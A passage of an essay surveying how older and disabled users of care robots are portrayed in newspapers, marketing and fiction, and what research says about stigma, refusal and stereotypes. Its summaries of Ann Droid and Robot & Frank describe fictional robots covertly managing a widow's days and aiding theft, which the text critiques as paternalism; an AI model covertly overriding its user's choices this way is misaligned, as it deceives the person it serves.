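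Options cost money, though, and someone has to choose the robot's default settings. A person who finds menus hard to use may never change them.

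## News, advertising and fiction

The first episode of *Ann Droid*, a BBC comedy about a widow and her robot carer, attracted 7.6 million viewers in 28 days, according to Hibbs (2026), in *Ann Droid season 2 confirmed by BBC after huge acclaim*. Far more people will encounter care robots on a screen or in a newspaper than in someone's home. Journalists, advertisers and scriptwriters don't all need to portray the same kind of user. An advertiser may be selling to the user's daughter, whereas a comedy writer needs the user to be the main character.

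### Five newspapers over twenty years

*Hopes and fears regarding care robots* covers 545 newspaper articles that mentioned robots together with older people or care. Researchers from Ireland, France, Japan and Hong Kong searched one broadsheet in each of five places, from January 2001 to September 2020, for articles that combined a word for "robot" with a word such as "ageing", "older people", "care" or "dementia". At least two of the researchers checked the results.

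| Newspaper | Articles | Articles featuring robots for disabled people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yomiuri Shimbun (Japan) | 281 | 65 | 23% |
| Le Monde (France) | 94 | 5 | 5% |
| Ming Pao (Hong Kong) | 74 | 7 | 9% |
| The Times (Great Britain) | 71 | 4 | 6% |
| The Irish Times (Ireland) | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| All five | 545 | 83 | 15% |

More than half of the articles come from Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun, so totals for the five papers mostly reflect its coverage. That coverage jumped in 2013, the year the Japanese government announced a development plan for care robots, and again in 2017, then fell after 2018.

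The researchers sorted the articles into promises, fears, mixed views, news about Japan, news about Covid-19, and a remainder of events and products. Promises were prominent everywhere. Many articles presented robots as a promising industry or as the answer to an ageing society, and often as both. One Japanese entrepreneur, who wanted to make his area a hub for robot makers, described his dream of a "robotics nursing apartment". A parliamentary candidate in Ehime argued that an ageing society and a shrinking workforce made care robots necessary. Stories like these present older people as a source of demand and include little about what any one of them might want from a robot.

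Coverage differed most clearly between regions in the fears it expressed. Once care robots became a domestic matter, from about 2012, opinion in the British and French papers split, with writers worrying that robots would deceive people and weaken their ties to other humans and to animals. The Hong Kong paper reported mainly on the economy and publicity events, with little criticism. The Japanese paper very rarely raised ethical concerns, and the worry one company head expressed there was a shortage of engineers.

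The newspapers also carried opposing arguments about robots and isolation. Professor Ishiguro of Osaka University told the Yomiuri Shimbun that many older people live alone, that some people are shy, and that anyone can talk to a robot without hesitation. To explain Western resistance, the Hong Kong paper quoted an Edinburgh academic who suggested that people feared "non-human" care would leave older people more isolated.

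Ishiguro and the people who fear isolation disagree about the robot, but both portray the older person as alone and passive. Some of the critical articles rely quite heavily on this image. One asked whether "some of the most vulnerable citizens" should get their care from a machine because it is cheap. Another objected to the idea of robots "in the homes of all dependent people". Both may be sound objections to bad policy, but they describe users much as the sales pitch does.

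The study is limited in what it can show about stereotypes because the researchers coded the hopes and fears about robots in the articles, but not how the articles described the people using the robots. When they call European coverage more "nuanced", they mean its treatment of the technology. Coverage could become far more sceptical of care robots without changing how it portrays older people.

They also argue that criticism can strengthen the promise of robots, because debating the ethics of robot carers takes their arrival for granted. This seems true of some articles, but the study doesn't test it, and public objections could just as well be one reason care robots have spread so slowly.

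European newspapers often treated Japan as a preview of the future, where people welcome machines into private life. Will Humphries wrote half-jokingly in The Times that the Japanese and the Americans "cannot wait to be pampered" by robots, while the British expect them to turn evil and take everyone's jobs. The robot-loving Japanese grandmother is also a stereotype, and the researchers doubt that it is accurate. Some Japanese care home staff rejected the lifting robot Hug.

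The study covers only one newspaper from each place, and it cautions against sweeping conclusions. Part of the gap between East Asia and Europe may reflect what readers expect of a broadsheet, since one paper may aim to report industrial policy and another to challenge it. The Irish results rest on 25 articles from nearly twenty years. The study leaves out television, tabloids and local papers.

### Where disabled people appear in the news

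Outside Japan, only 18 of 264 articles featured robots for disabled people. The search terms partly explain this. The search would have found an article about a student with a robotic arm only if it also used a word such as "care" or "ageing". The figures therefore show how rarely disabled people appear in coverage of care robots for older people, but not how much coverage they get elsewhere.

Most of these articles described what the machines do and how engineers developed them. A few of the recent ones were about the user's social life. One described OriHime, a Japanese robot with a camera and microphone. A person who cannot leave their bed controls it with a smartphone. The robot goes where the user wants to be, and the user talks through it to the people there.

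In a pandemic story from Hong Kong, a hospital used a robot with a video link so that a family could talk to their grandmother twice a week. The technology is similar to OriHime's, but the hospital arranged the calls and the robot came to her, whereas with OriHime the person in bed decides whom to visit. The two portrayals differ mostly in who starts the conversation. If the grandmother made calls herself, a reporter could easily tell the story that way.

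### Korean coverage

Nam (2026), in *Discourses on Care Technologies for the Elderly and People with Disabilities*, covered a wider range of outlets in a single country, searching 11 national newspapers and 5 major broadcasters in South Korea for "care robot" from January 2020 to January 2025. Nam sorted 236 articles into nine themes. Support for isolated areas and vulnerable groups was by far the largest, with 109 articles (46%). Regional plans to attract the care industry had 29, the development of the technology 25, and responses to AI-based care for older people 22. Only 18 articles covered the results of care services and how users responded.

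Nam concludes that the media rarely reported ethical problems or resistance, or discussed what the robots mean to older and disabled people. The study covers 16 outlets, which addresses one of the main objections to the five-newspaper comparison and makes it less likely that the uncritical tone was peculiar to the Yomiuri Shimbun or Ming Pao.

The largest theme, robots as relief for the vulnerable, is also the hardest to interpret. "Vulnerable" may be Nam's word rather than the journalists', and some of the people in those articles surely are vulnerable. Local governments hand out talking dolls, which presumably leads to a steady supply of such stories. Nam's summary also doesn't separate older from disabled people. Still, Korean readers who follow the subject will have read about robots as relief for the vulnerable several times as often as they have read a user's opinion of one.

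### One story, read slowly

Counts like these can't show how a story treats the people in it. The Associated Press report on Brenda and Brian Marquis, the New Hampshire couple with the wheeled robot Robbie, is sympathetic and fairly sober, but its headline and text portray them rather differently.

ABC News published an article under a headline in which a robot "is helping an ailing couple stay in their home", which presents the couple only as receiving help. In the article itself, the Marquises act from the first sentence. They have outlived their second service dog, Booker T. Bones, and still need help with some of the harder parts of the day, so they look for something else. They find a robot, Brenda writes to the professor, and the couple name the robot Robbie. Brenda describes the couple's "physical, cognitive and emotional disabilities", which is much more exact than "ailing".

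Brenda also explains the problem the robot is meant to solve, which many such stories leave to an engineer. Brian first appears when the robot asks him whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no, and the reader learns about his brain injury in the same sentence. His first quoted word is "Yes". This introduces him as a man who complies, but it isn't neglect, since interviewing somebody with dementia takes time and care, and a video published with the story has both of them talking about the robot. It would help to know how often he says no, and what the robot does then.

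The story also seems to give Robbie too much credit for keeping the couple at home. The robot spends much of the day at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom. Its prompts to Brian may well be valuable, since they spare Brenda from repeating "drink something" all afternoon, but that isn't evidence that the couple would otherwise have had to move out. Brenda is the person whose work most obviously keeps Brian at home, and the headline describes her as one half of an ailing couple.

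The story explains the shortage of carers better than most policy documents do. It mentions that the oldest baby boomers turn 80 this year, but attributes the lack of home care aides to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads. It calls a lifelike home robot like Rosie, the maid in *The Jetsons*, "still mostly a pipe dream", and points out that a humanoid could fall on someone who can't get out of the way.

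### Selling robots

Companies that sell to older people also portray them as frail. In *Representations of Old Age in the Consumer Electronics World*, Fernández Ardèvol (2019) examined how exhibitors at the 2019 Consumer Electronics Show, a large American technology fair, presented later life. The home and companion robot industry was one of the main examples. Fernández Ardèvol found that product descriptions equated old age with the "fourth age", a stage of dependence, fragility and decline. Designers also compared their products for older people to products for children, presenting both groups as needing to be watched because of their assumed weaknesses.

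Marketing care robots in the language of baby monitors makes commercial sense. A camera that alerts someone in another room works the same way over a cot as over an armchair, and the same 50-year-old may buy both. But parents are entitled to monitor a toddler without asking, and they expect to stop as the child grows more capable. A daughter has no such right over her mother, and describing the product like a baby monitor makes it easy for her to forget that.

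The study was published as a single paragraph, without counts, quotations or product names, so it does not show how many exhibitors talked like this or how explicit they were. The design that Pepper's marketers defended also uses childhood to sell the robot, but in this case the robot is presented as the child.

The Associated Press story says little about how care robots were sold in 2026, and what it does say only partly fits the 2019 finding. Hello Robot presents its Stretch machines as plain tools. Its chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, calls the product "very practical, pragmatic" and thinks a humanoid shape would raise expectations too high. The pitch is not childish, and it describes the machine's abilities without mentioning the buyer's weaknesses. ElliQ, a swivelling tabletop device, is closer to the older pattern because its makers designed it specifically as a companion for older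 people. One executive's remarks and one product description are too little evidence to show whether the industry has changed, and Hello Robot has an obvious reason to praise plainness because its own robot is plain.

Advertisers also have reasons to avoid showing frailty. Shew (2022) points out in *How To Get A Story Wrong* that stigma puts people off hearing aids, canes, walkers and alarm buttons, even when these would be useful. She gives the example of forearm crutches, which are mechanically better than underarm crutches and easier on the joints. Americans associate them with long-term disability and mostly use underarm crutches instead.

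Marketing to disabled customers tends to make grander claims. Shew complains that marketers tell them a technology will change their lives, never that it will make things a bit better. A brochure for the Swiss stair-climbing wheelchair that The Daily Beast criticised used the words "futuristic" and "forward-looking technology". The disabled writer compared this language to a science-fiction trailer, and wanted to know whether anyone nearby could repair the wheelchair.

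### The pitiable and the inspirational

Shew lists five stock figures in stories about disability. Three are hostile portrayals: the faker who cheats the benefits system, the embittered villain, and the sinner who brought their disability on themselves. The other two are friendlier and better suited to a story about a robot.

The pitiable disabled person is a stock character who gives someone else a chance to be kind. Every spring, American news outlets praise teenagers who invite a disabled classmate to the school prom, and the classmate's main role in the story is to be invited. For decades the comedian Jerry Lewis raised money for muscular dystrophy research with television appeals that relied on the same pity. Some of the children who had appeared on the fundraising posters grew up to campaign against him as "Jerry's Orphans". In stories about technology, an engineer can take the role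 of the kind classmate.

One stereotype is the inspirational disabled person, who overcomes disability by willpower or with a device. The typical image is an amputee on running blades above the slogan "The only disability in life is a bad attitude". The activist Stella Young objected to the slogan, saying that smiling at a flight of stairs has never turned it into a ramp. Many disabled people call such portrayals "inspiration porn" because they use disabled people to make others feel good.

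Shew rejects the inspirational figure for several reasons, while accepting that it looks like the best of the five. It presents disabled people as remarkable individuals who need gadgets, when they are a minority who need access, and it asks them to perform for an audience. It also works against disability rights, because people shouldn't have to be at their best to take part. Strangers who have absorbed it congratulate disabled people for doing ordinary things in public.

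The writer Vilissa Thompson, whom Shew quotes, "ardently" despises inspiration porn, but says that as an advocate for disabled Black girls and women she can't be choosy about coverage, because their stories get so little attention.

An exoskeleton is a powered frame, strapped to the body, that can move a paralysed person's legs so that they stand and walk. A story about one can begin with someone in a wheelchair, whom the audience pities, and end with the same person standing, to applause. In *Addressing Technoableism*, Shew quotes the late Bill Peace, who blogged as The Bad Cripple and thought such coverage had convinced the public that "all paralyzed people share one goal in life", to walk. Plenty of wheelchair users would put other things first, such as health care and a chair that fits.

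Shew argues that reporters show legs that don't work but leave out the surroundings, such as a missing ramp. She adds that the military funds much exoskeleton research, which uses disabled people as its humanitarian justification. She also says that news about exoskeletons and new prosthetic parts rarely features disabled users, and that reporters often quote designers or relatives instead.

Editing can distort even a good interview. Shew describes a BBC item about Nicky Ashwell, who had a new prosthetic arm. The headline included the words "I feel liberated", but Ashwell was talking about riding a bicycle. The arm made cycling easier, though as Shew says, riding a bicycle probably feels liberating to anyone.

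Shew supports these claims with headlines and cases but no counts, so "rarely" is her impression as a well-informed reader. Some of the rhetoric is also exaggerated. The poet Jillian Weise writes that exoskeletons are something "none of us use", while Shew allows that they may sometimes be useful. Someone recently paralysed may badly want to stand up, and a reporter is right to give that person's view. The criticism applies to coverage that assumes every wheelchair user has the same wish.

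What happens after a launch matters more to users but gets less attention. The writer in The Daily Beast describes the usual cycle: "Tech companies announce, the media pounce, and then the companies renounce." Shew gives the example of the iBot, a wheelchair that could raise its user to standing height. Some wheelchair users loved it, but its makers misjudged how medical devices reach people. Neither public programmes nor private insurers would pay for it, and it failed commercially.

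Her own article, by contrast, is about a battery. Her mobility scooter broke down halfway over a crossing in downtown Los Angeles, and her husband pushed her to the kerb just ahead of the traffic. Of the three repair shops she found, one had closed down, one was shut on Sundays, and the third could get her the part on Thursday. The repair cost her $140, and the breakdown would have kept her stuck for five days. No editor would call a new battery life-changing, but she needed one to go out.

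Stories about refusing a device can be good ones too. Shew retells a mother's account of offering a new five-fingered hand to her son Thaddeus, who was born without one hand. He turned it down because he didn't want to lose the feeling at the end of his wrist, had his own ways of doing things, and suspected other children would only want to play with his robot hand. His mother was devastated, and then she listened to his reasons.

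### What Frank and Sue want

Fiction has room to show what a care robot's user wants. Two works released fourteen years apart do this, and both begin with a son getting a robot for a parent who didn't ask for one. *Robot & Frank* (2012) is an American film about Frank, a retired burglar with worsening dementia who lives alone. His son is tired of the weekly drive to see him and reluctant to put him in a home. *Ann Droid*, written by Diane Morgan and Sarah Kendall, is set in 2029 and follows Sue, a recent widow whose son Michael is moving out to rescue his marriage. In *Ann Droid*, a review for the comedy website Chortle, Bennett (2026) notes that Michael buys the robot to ease his guilt because human help costs too much. According to theartsdesk's *Ann Droid, BBC One review*, he gets it for her "whether his mother likes it or not". Brenda Marquis, by contrast, went looking for a robot herself.

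In the film *Robot & Frank*, Frank's care robot arrives with plans for a fixed routine, healthy activities and a vegetable garden, but Frank wants to steal things and impress the local librarian, Jennifer. He warms to the robot when he realises that it can't tell a legal hobby from an illegal one and that planning a burglary counts as mental exercise. Together they steal an antique copy of *Don Quixote* from Jennifer's library, then a rich neighbour's jewels. The story can be read as an example of what the sociologist Madeleine Akrich called a script, meaning the assumptions about users that designers build into a technology. The robot was designed for a docile patient, and Frank finds a use for it that he prefers.

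The film is equally critical of the robot's opponents. Frank's daughter Madison finds the machine ethically objectionable and comes home to get rid of it, but Frank insists on keeping it. Madison acts on principle, while her brother is short of time, but neither has asked their father what he thinks. Some of the newspaper critics also fail to ask older people for their views.

In *Robot & Frank*, Frank has forgotten that Jennifer is his ex-wife, but he can still pick a lock and mislead the police. The film shows his memory loss without treating it as the loss of his other abilities, as a stereotype would. Even so, he makes his last big decision with the robot's help. It persuades him to erase its memory, which could be used to convict him, by arguing that it isn't a person and exists only to help him. He ends up in a care home, where he tells his son in a note where he hid the jewels.

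Sue has no dementia. She has low blood pressure and a broken arm after a collapse. She understandably dislikes being told that she "had a fall", a phrase people use almost only of older people. Her "frenemy" Phyllis shows the warm sort of ageism. Frost (2026), in *Why Diane Morgan’s Ann Droid has a message that is truly poignant*, quotes one of Phyllis's compliments: "It's terrific you're trying to learn a skill." Viewers laugh at Phyllis, who is no younger than the people she patronises.

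Reilly's *Diane Morgan debuts new images for BBC sitcom Ann Droid* quotes the BBC's synopsis, in which the robot is at first Sue's "worst nightmare", until she finds it handy for "settling scores" and for the jobs her son never does. She names it Linda, after a sister she can't stand. She decides to send it back, but changes her mind when she finds that Linda has planted the rose Sue bought in memory of her husband and had been unable to plant. Later, against Linda's advice, Sue offers to sell her house to pay for her son's flat, then withdraws the offer once she is sober. The show portrays Sue as making her own decisions, including bad ones.

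Whoever pays still has power over the arrangement. Michael brings the robot into the house and sends it away in the last episode because he can't afford it. Sue gets Linda back only by driving out to look for her and accidentally running her over.

The robot overrules Sue as well, more gently. In that last episode Linda fills Sue's days with dance classes and other outings, and Sue later discovers that they were meant to distract her from her wedding anniversary. Ghosh and colleagues, who wrote about paternalism in assistive robots, would count this as a clear case because Sue didn't know the aim, but the show presents it as devotion. Both may be true, though people would judge a real company much more harshly if it scheduled a widow's week to keep her from thinking about her husband. The first episode is more sceptical about machines that look after people. Sue trips over heated slippers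 that Linda recommended, hits her head and wakes up in hospital, where a nurse tells her that she can go home only because she has Linda.

Both stories move from refusal to attachment. Bennett calls this a classic romantic-comedy formula, and a six-episode comedy about a robot probably needs it. But the formula treats an older person's refusal as an initial obstacle, much as research on acceptance does, and leaves little room for a user who rightly sends the robot back in the first week.

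Loneliness remains the premise of *Ann Droid*. Sue says she doesn't want to do "this bit" alone, and Frost's favourite moment is Linda telling her, "You are not alone. You have me." Morgan told What to Watch that she was thrilled the BBC had commissioned a programme about AI "and how it will affect your mum", a joke that places the viewer in Michael's generation. According to an Irish Times review (2026), however, the show is about a society that writes off older people as "superfluous irritants". The other characters support that reading. Eileen, who is 81, runs a charity shop and isn't waiting for anyone to rescue her, though she has time for a cup of tea because all her friends are dead.

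Cardiff University researchers Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis compare Linda with real machines in Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026). Current companion systems are mostly screens, speakers and robotic pets, and none of them can help someone up after a fall, wash them or dress them. Most humanoids run for between 90 minutes and five hours on a charge, so the camping trip in the fifth episode would not be possible today. Today's systems are best at detecting falls and prompting people, which is roughly Robbie's job in New Hampshire. Galvez Trigo and Willis are more interested in how Linda nags Sue into seeing her friends. A machine could do that now if its owner had friends nearby and wanted to be nagged.

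## What the portrayals do to the people portrayed

In *Robot & Frank* and *Ann Droid*, a parent who never asked for a robot carer grows fond of one. Critics of the usual portrayals expect worse outcomes in real life. They argue that people turn down robots that mark them as frail, that older people come to believe the stereotype and their health suffers, and that relatives, doctors and strangers treat people differently once they see them through it.

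The evidence for these claims is uneven. Interviews leave little doubt that some people refuse robots to avoid looking frail, but they can't show how many. Long-term studies have found worse health among people with negative views of ageing, but haven't established whether those views cause the worse health. Experiments have found that a device, or the way a robot talks about its user, can change strangers' opinions of the user, but most of these experiments used invented scenarios.

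### "Not for me"

In the best-known account of refusal, *'But obviously not for me'* (2010), Louis Neven studied a laboratory test of a prototype health robot. The designers pictured a future user who would both need and want the robot. The older people testing it pictured a lonely person who lacked care and company, and they did not see themselves that way. They presented themselves as healthy, independent people who were helping the researchers, which let them enjoy the robot without counting as old or in need of care.

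The testers rejected the stereotype only for themselves and kept applying it to other older people. The designers kept their picture of the user and did not work the testers' views into the design. Neven argues that designers could prevent some later refusals by taking such comments seriously. However, the testers may have been right that the health robot was for someone else, since they were healthy volunteers.

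People who do need care can feel the same discomfort. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025) placed a tabletop robot in the homes of 32 older people in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands for two to six weeks. All of them were receiving professional care, yet some were ashamed of the robot. *Acceptance of AI-based assistive technologies for autonomy support among older adults* describes an Italian study of 20 people with an average age of 78. Most liked the robot ASTRO and thought it could make them safer and spare their carers work, but they often saw owning one as an admission of physical or cognitive problems.

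*How Well Do Older Adult Fitness Technologies Match User Needs and Preferences?*, a review, quotes a person who thought an assistive robot must be for "very handicapped" people and added, "I'd rather die than live with a robot." Talking software without a robot's body can provoke a similar reaction. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (2025) reports that some older people took its assistive features as a sign of "being old and weak".

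In interviews for *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, some participants found robots childish and more suitable for people with dementia. Like Neven's testers, they applied the stereotype to other people, in this case a group with less chance to object.

### Taking a robot to a coffee shop

Dosso, Kailley and colleagues (2023), in *Older adult perspectives on emotion and stigma in social robots*, asked people about being seen with a robot. In the summer of 2021 they held seven online workshops from Vancouver with 27 older people, two of whom had dementia, and 17 care partners of people with dementia. The participants watched videos of MiRo, a pet-like robot, and T-Top, a tabletop prototype, and saw a short live demonstration of MiRo. The researchers then asked whether participants would show a robot to visitors at home or take it to a coffee shop.

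Some people would happily have shown off a robot. One care partner imagined people talking about "that eccentric lady bringing her little robot", and another feared that strangers would "question my competence in whatever I do". Others thought a robot might counter prejudice. A man with dementia said it could help people understand that he was "able to deal with something in my life by using a device".

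Every remark the paper quotes about being judged came from a care partner. The quotations are only a selection, but some of this stigma may be relatives' fear on someone else's behalf. Only two people with dementia took part, so the man's optimism doesn't show how people with dementia generally feel. Nobody in the workshops had taken a robot out for coffee, and ten of the 25 older people without dementia were in their fifties.

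Dosso and colleagues suggest that designers and advertisers could present robots as conversation starters that teach others about ageing and dementia. This would suit the care partner who wanted to use a robot as a "calling card". It would also give users the job of explaining dementia to strangers, which they may not want to do when they go out for coffee.

### Devices that disabled people hide or refuse

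Klein, Prodinger and colleagues (2026) found in *Assistive Robots and Reasonable Work Assignment Reduce Perceived Stigma toward Persons with Disabilities* that most studies of stigma and assistive robots concern older people, and few concern disabled people of working age. The closest evidence on disabled people's reactions to robots comes from research on other devices.

Meyer and Asbrock (2018) report in *Disabled or Cyborg?* that until 2008 the only electric hand prosthesis on the market had one motor and a fixed pinch grip, and had to be worn under a flesh-coloured plastic glove that stained easily. They think the glove conveyed shame because it showed that the wearer was trying to hide the missing hand, and often failed to hide it. This is an interpretation of the product's design rather than a survey finding about its wearers. Newer hands come in black or white, and people wear them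 uncovered or under a transparent glove.

Workers who wear exoskeletons may face a similar problem. Mandl, Bretschneider and colleagues (2022), in *Embodied Digital Technologies*, cite research suggesting that these workers may feel inferior or look dependent to their colleagues.

Disabled people also refuse devices for reasons that have little to do with looking frail. Thaddeus, the boy in Ashley Shew's story, turned down a five-fingered hand because he wanted to keep the feeling at the end of his wrist. Klein and colleagues mention a study in which people with spinal cord injuries named the wheelchair as the greatest limit on their participation in daily life. Stigma could explain part of that, but so could ill-fitting chairs or buildings full of steps. Stigma plausibly leads disabled people to reject care robots, but the case for this is weaker than it is for older people.

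### Other reasons to say no

Poor function is probably the most common reason people reject social robots. Dosso's participants raised limited practical use more often than any other drawback, in six of the seven workshops. One called social robots toys that would mostly encourage the grandchildren to visit, and another would have been interested if the robot vacuumed the floor. The robot in Hofstede's trial spoke reminders that carers had entered, but it couldn't respond to anything people said. Hofstede and colleagues concluded that interactivity and personalisation mattered most to users, ahead of dignity. Poor performance was also the most common obstacle in the review of home studies described earlier.

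Cost can hide concerns about stigma as well as compete with them. In the interviews behind *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, stigma came up only with wearable devices, not with the humanoid robot Pepper. The researchers attribute this to Pepper being expensive and hard to buy. People may not worry about how they would look with a machine they never expect to own, so the fact that they didn't mention stigma doesn't show that they would be comfortable with one.

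Privacy concerns are hard to separate from stigma. *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults' Acceptance*, a review of research on home cameras, quotes someone who disliked the idea of lying down for a "little granny nap" because "that thing up there is going to tell somebody on the other end". Anyone might object to that camera, but only an older person is likely to have a nap reported as a possible symptom.

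In Zafrani's survey about the exercise robot Gymmy, fear of technology had a considerably larger influence than trust on what people expected of the robot. In *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, Swiss researchers attributed refusals among people with an average age of 87 to their generation and unfamiliarity. Many of these people said they were "too old" to learn. The researchers treat this as separate from stigma, but it is also a stereotype the speakers applied to themselves.

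All of these explanations can lead others to underrate the person refusing. In *Circumspect Users*, Barros Pena, Clarke and colleagues argue that many older people are cautious about digital technology because they have thought critically about its role in society.

The explanations lead to different predictions. A high price or bad speech recognition should put off a buyer of 35 as much as one of 75. If stigma is responsible, the same robot should do better when the seller stops describing it as a robot for older people, or when its owner can use it without being seen. None of these studies offered people the same robot under two descriptions, so they support only the modest claim that stigma is a real reason for refusal, usually one among several.

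### When people believe it of themselves

The psychologist Becca Levy's stereotype embodiment theory describes how a prejudice about other people can become a belief about oneself:

1. Children meet stereotypes of older people, such as the loving grandmother and the grumpy, forgetful old man, and absorb them long before the stereotypes apply to them.
2. As people age, they start to apply the stereotypes to themselves, often without noticing.
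3. The resulting view of their own ageing affects their health in three ways. It can lower their confidence and will to live, lead them to exercise less or skip medicines, and cause stress that harms the body.

On this theory, stereotypes affect people more strongly when something makes old age personally relevant to them. Receiving a robot that reminds them to drink could do this, though nobody seems to have tested it.

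*Impact of self‐perception of aging on mortality of older patients in oncology* summarises several of the long-term studies behind the theory. All of them compare people who have more negative views of ageing with people who have less negative ones.

| Outcome | Length of study | Result for people with more negative views |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 38 years, 385 people | 30.2% greater decline |
| Heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 38 years | 25% had one, compared with 13% |
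| Ability to function physically | 18 years | Worse at follow-up |
| Dementia | 4 years | More likely to develop it |

Their memory scores fell by about a third more than other people's. *What do we really know about age-related stereotypes and well-being* reports that several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found effects in the same direction.

It is much harder to show that the beliefs cause the illness. People whose memory is already failing have good reason to feel gloomy about ageing, so early dementia may explain the beliefs, which is a serious problem for a four-year study. This matters less over 38 years, because few people would have had early signs of a stroke that far ahead. But poverty, or a childhood among relatives who fell ill young, could produce both a bleak view of ageing and bad health decades later, and researchers can adjust only for the influences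 they have measured.

The proposed causal steps have some support. In *Self-Perceptions of Aging, Cognitive Function, and Physical Activity*, Connelly (2020) found that, among 7,990 Americans aged 65 and over, those with more positive views of their own ageing had better cognitive function. Physical activity accounted for part of the link. But Connelly measured everything at one time, so fitter people may simply have felt better about ageing. The commentary on age stereotypes reports that a blood marker of inflammation partly explained the link between people's views and their survival, but *Psychosocial and biological pathways to aging* describes the evidence on biological markers as still scarce.

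Some laboratory experiments directly test whether stereotypes cause harm. *Subjective aging and psychological well-being in older adults* reports that older people remembered less, walked more slowly and had stronger cardiovascular reactions to stress after researchers exposed them to negative age stereotypes too briefly for them to notice. These effects are short-term, and psychologists have had trouble reproducing other experiments of this type. A randomised trial is a better test, and *Reframing Expectations about aging* sets out the plan for one that will try to improve people's views of their own ageing. The programme also promotes exercise, so if the participants' health improves, it may be unclear which part helped.

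Even if Levy is right about health, portrayals of care robots would affect it only indirectly. A person's view of their own ageing depends more on personal experience, biography and personality than on society's stereotypes, according to *Shifting self-perceptions of ageing*. Portrayals of care robots are a small part of what people hear about old age over a lifetime, so their effect on health is probably small.

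The theory also fits disabled people less well. Many were born disabled or became disabled young, so they didn't spend decades absorbing stereotypes about disability before those stereotypes applied to them. Meyer and Asbrock cite research on a more direct process, in which constantly being seen as incompetent harms disabled people's motivation, performance and wellbeing.

### How other people see the user

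In *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes* (Chita-Tegmark, Ackerman and Scheutz, 2019), 188 Americans read a scene in which a robot reports to a health care provider on a patient's progress. In one version the robot concentrated on how faithfully the patient had followed the plan, and in the other it described the patient's needs and choices. The patient had missed the same number of medicines and exercise sessions in both. Participants then rated the patient on qualities such as honesty, competence and self-discipline.

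People had a better opinion of the patient when the robot mentioned needs and choices (1.93 versus 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 4). The researchers repeated the experiment with 254 people, using scenes about weight loss, dance lessons and firefighter training, and found the same effect overall, though the difference was not significant for weight loss alone.

Such impressions can affect care. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues cite a study in which doctors were almost three times as likely to recommend intensive care for a hypothetical patient described as upbeat and courageous as for one described as sad and discouraged. But their own participants were lay people who knew nothing else about the patient, and a nurse who has known someone for a year should be harder to sway.

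The experiment shows that a robot's wording can affect how people see its user. The evidence on whether the mere presence of a device does so is partly favourable to robots. Meyer and Asbrock used the stereotype content model to ask 314 people how warm and competent their society considers various groups. On a five-point scale, disabled people with bionic prostheses scored almost a point higher for competence than disabled people in general, and no lower for warmth. They still scored 0.31 below non-disabled people. The label mattered a great deal, because "cyborgs" scored as low for warmth as homeless people.

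The effect was much weaker when 87 other participants judged individual men from photographs and short descriptions. Men with simple devices or a wheelchair already averaged 3.92 out of 5 for competence, against 4.29 for men with the most advanced technology, a difference just short of statistical significance. Mandl and colleagues had 459 people rate pictures and did find that judgments of both competence and morality varied with how advanced a prosthesis was.

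Klein and colleagues studied a robot rather than a prosthesis, though it was for work, not care. They asked 75 German workers to imagine working beside Mr M., whose forearm muscles are weak. In the first scene, he struggles to tighten 30 screws an hour, half the normal rate. In the others, he reaches the normal rate by doing an easier task, using a robot, or using a robot that everyone on the line may also use.

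Participants' negative beliefs about Mr M. averaged 2.64 out of 5 when he struggled, 2.30 when he had the easier task, 2.16 when he had his own robot and 2.03 when everybody could have one. The last result suggests that using a robot carries less stigma when it isn't reserved for disabled people. However, much of the improvement came from his higher output, and some could reflect the order of the scenes, since everyone saw him struggling first. Participants' wish to keep their distance from him hardly changed, at 2.26 when he struggled and 2.19 when he had his own robot.

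In these experiments, an assistive machine did not always lower other people's opinion of its user. But Mr M. earns a living and the prosthesis wearers are active adults, whereas a typical story about a care robot shows somebody receiving a reminder or a meal. A machine may improve people's opinion of active users and worsen their opinion of those shown receiving care. If competence seems to come from the device, people who cannot afford one or do not want one may also look worse by comparison.

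### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have varied how a care robot's user is portrayed and then measured the effect on older or disabled people. Experiments with scenes or videos of robot carers usually compare the robot with a human carer and measure how comfortable viewers say they feel.

A suitable experiment could use four versions of one news story. They would portray the same woman either as frail and lonely or as someone who chose the robot for her own reasons, each with and without a robot. The versions without a robot are needed because readers may react to the portrayal of frailty and not to the robot. The woman's diagnosis and the help she needs should stay the same in all four, or the experiment would only show that people distinguish between mild and severe illness.

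Each claimed effect needs its own participants and its own measure:

- **Refusal:** older and disabled people, with and without care needs, would receive a real offer to borrow the robot. The researchers would count who accepts it and who still uses it two months later.
- **Self-belief:** older people would see several such stories over some weeks and answer questions about their own ageing before and well after. Disabled people would need questions written for them, since the existing scales concern age.
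- **Treatment by others:** relatives, nurses and doctors would make a decision about a different older or disabled person, such as whether to discuss a treatment with the patient or with a daughter.

A study of how news stories affect readers' views of older people would have to be large. At the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed for each version is about 15.7 divided by the square of the expected effect, measured in standard deviations. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found an effect of about 0.7, which would take only 32 people per version to detect, but they asked about the specific patient the robot had described. A news story's effect on how readers see older people in general might be nearer 0.2, which would take about 390 people per version, or nearly 1,600 across four versions.

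## How text and image generators portray older and disabled people

An editor who wants a picture of an older person with a robot can now get one from an image generator, an AI system that makes pictures from written prompts. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to prompts, could draft the accompanying article. Since 2022, researchers have tested both kinds of system for stereotypes about older and disabled people. They usually use very short prompts, because the details a system adds show which associations it has learned.

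### How a generator fills the gaps

The prompt "a person reading a book" doesn't specify the person's age, sex or skin colour, or the room, but a picture has to show a particular person. A story can be a little vaguer, though a 500-word one about online banking still needs a customer with a name, a household and a problem.

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, choosing one of the likelier next pieces given the prompt and what it has already written. It learned these likelihoods from its training text. If most people in that text who think about career growth are in their twenties, the model will usually choose words that suit a 26-year-old. Once it has given a character a first job, the rest of the story has to fit. This can happen without anyone programming a preference for young people.

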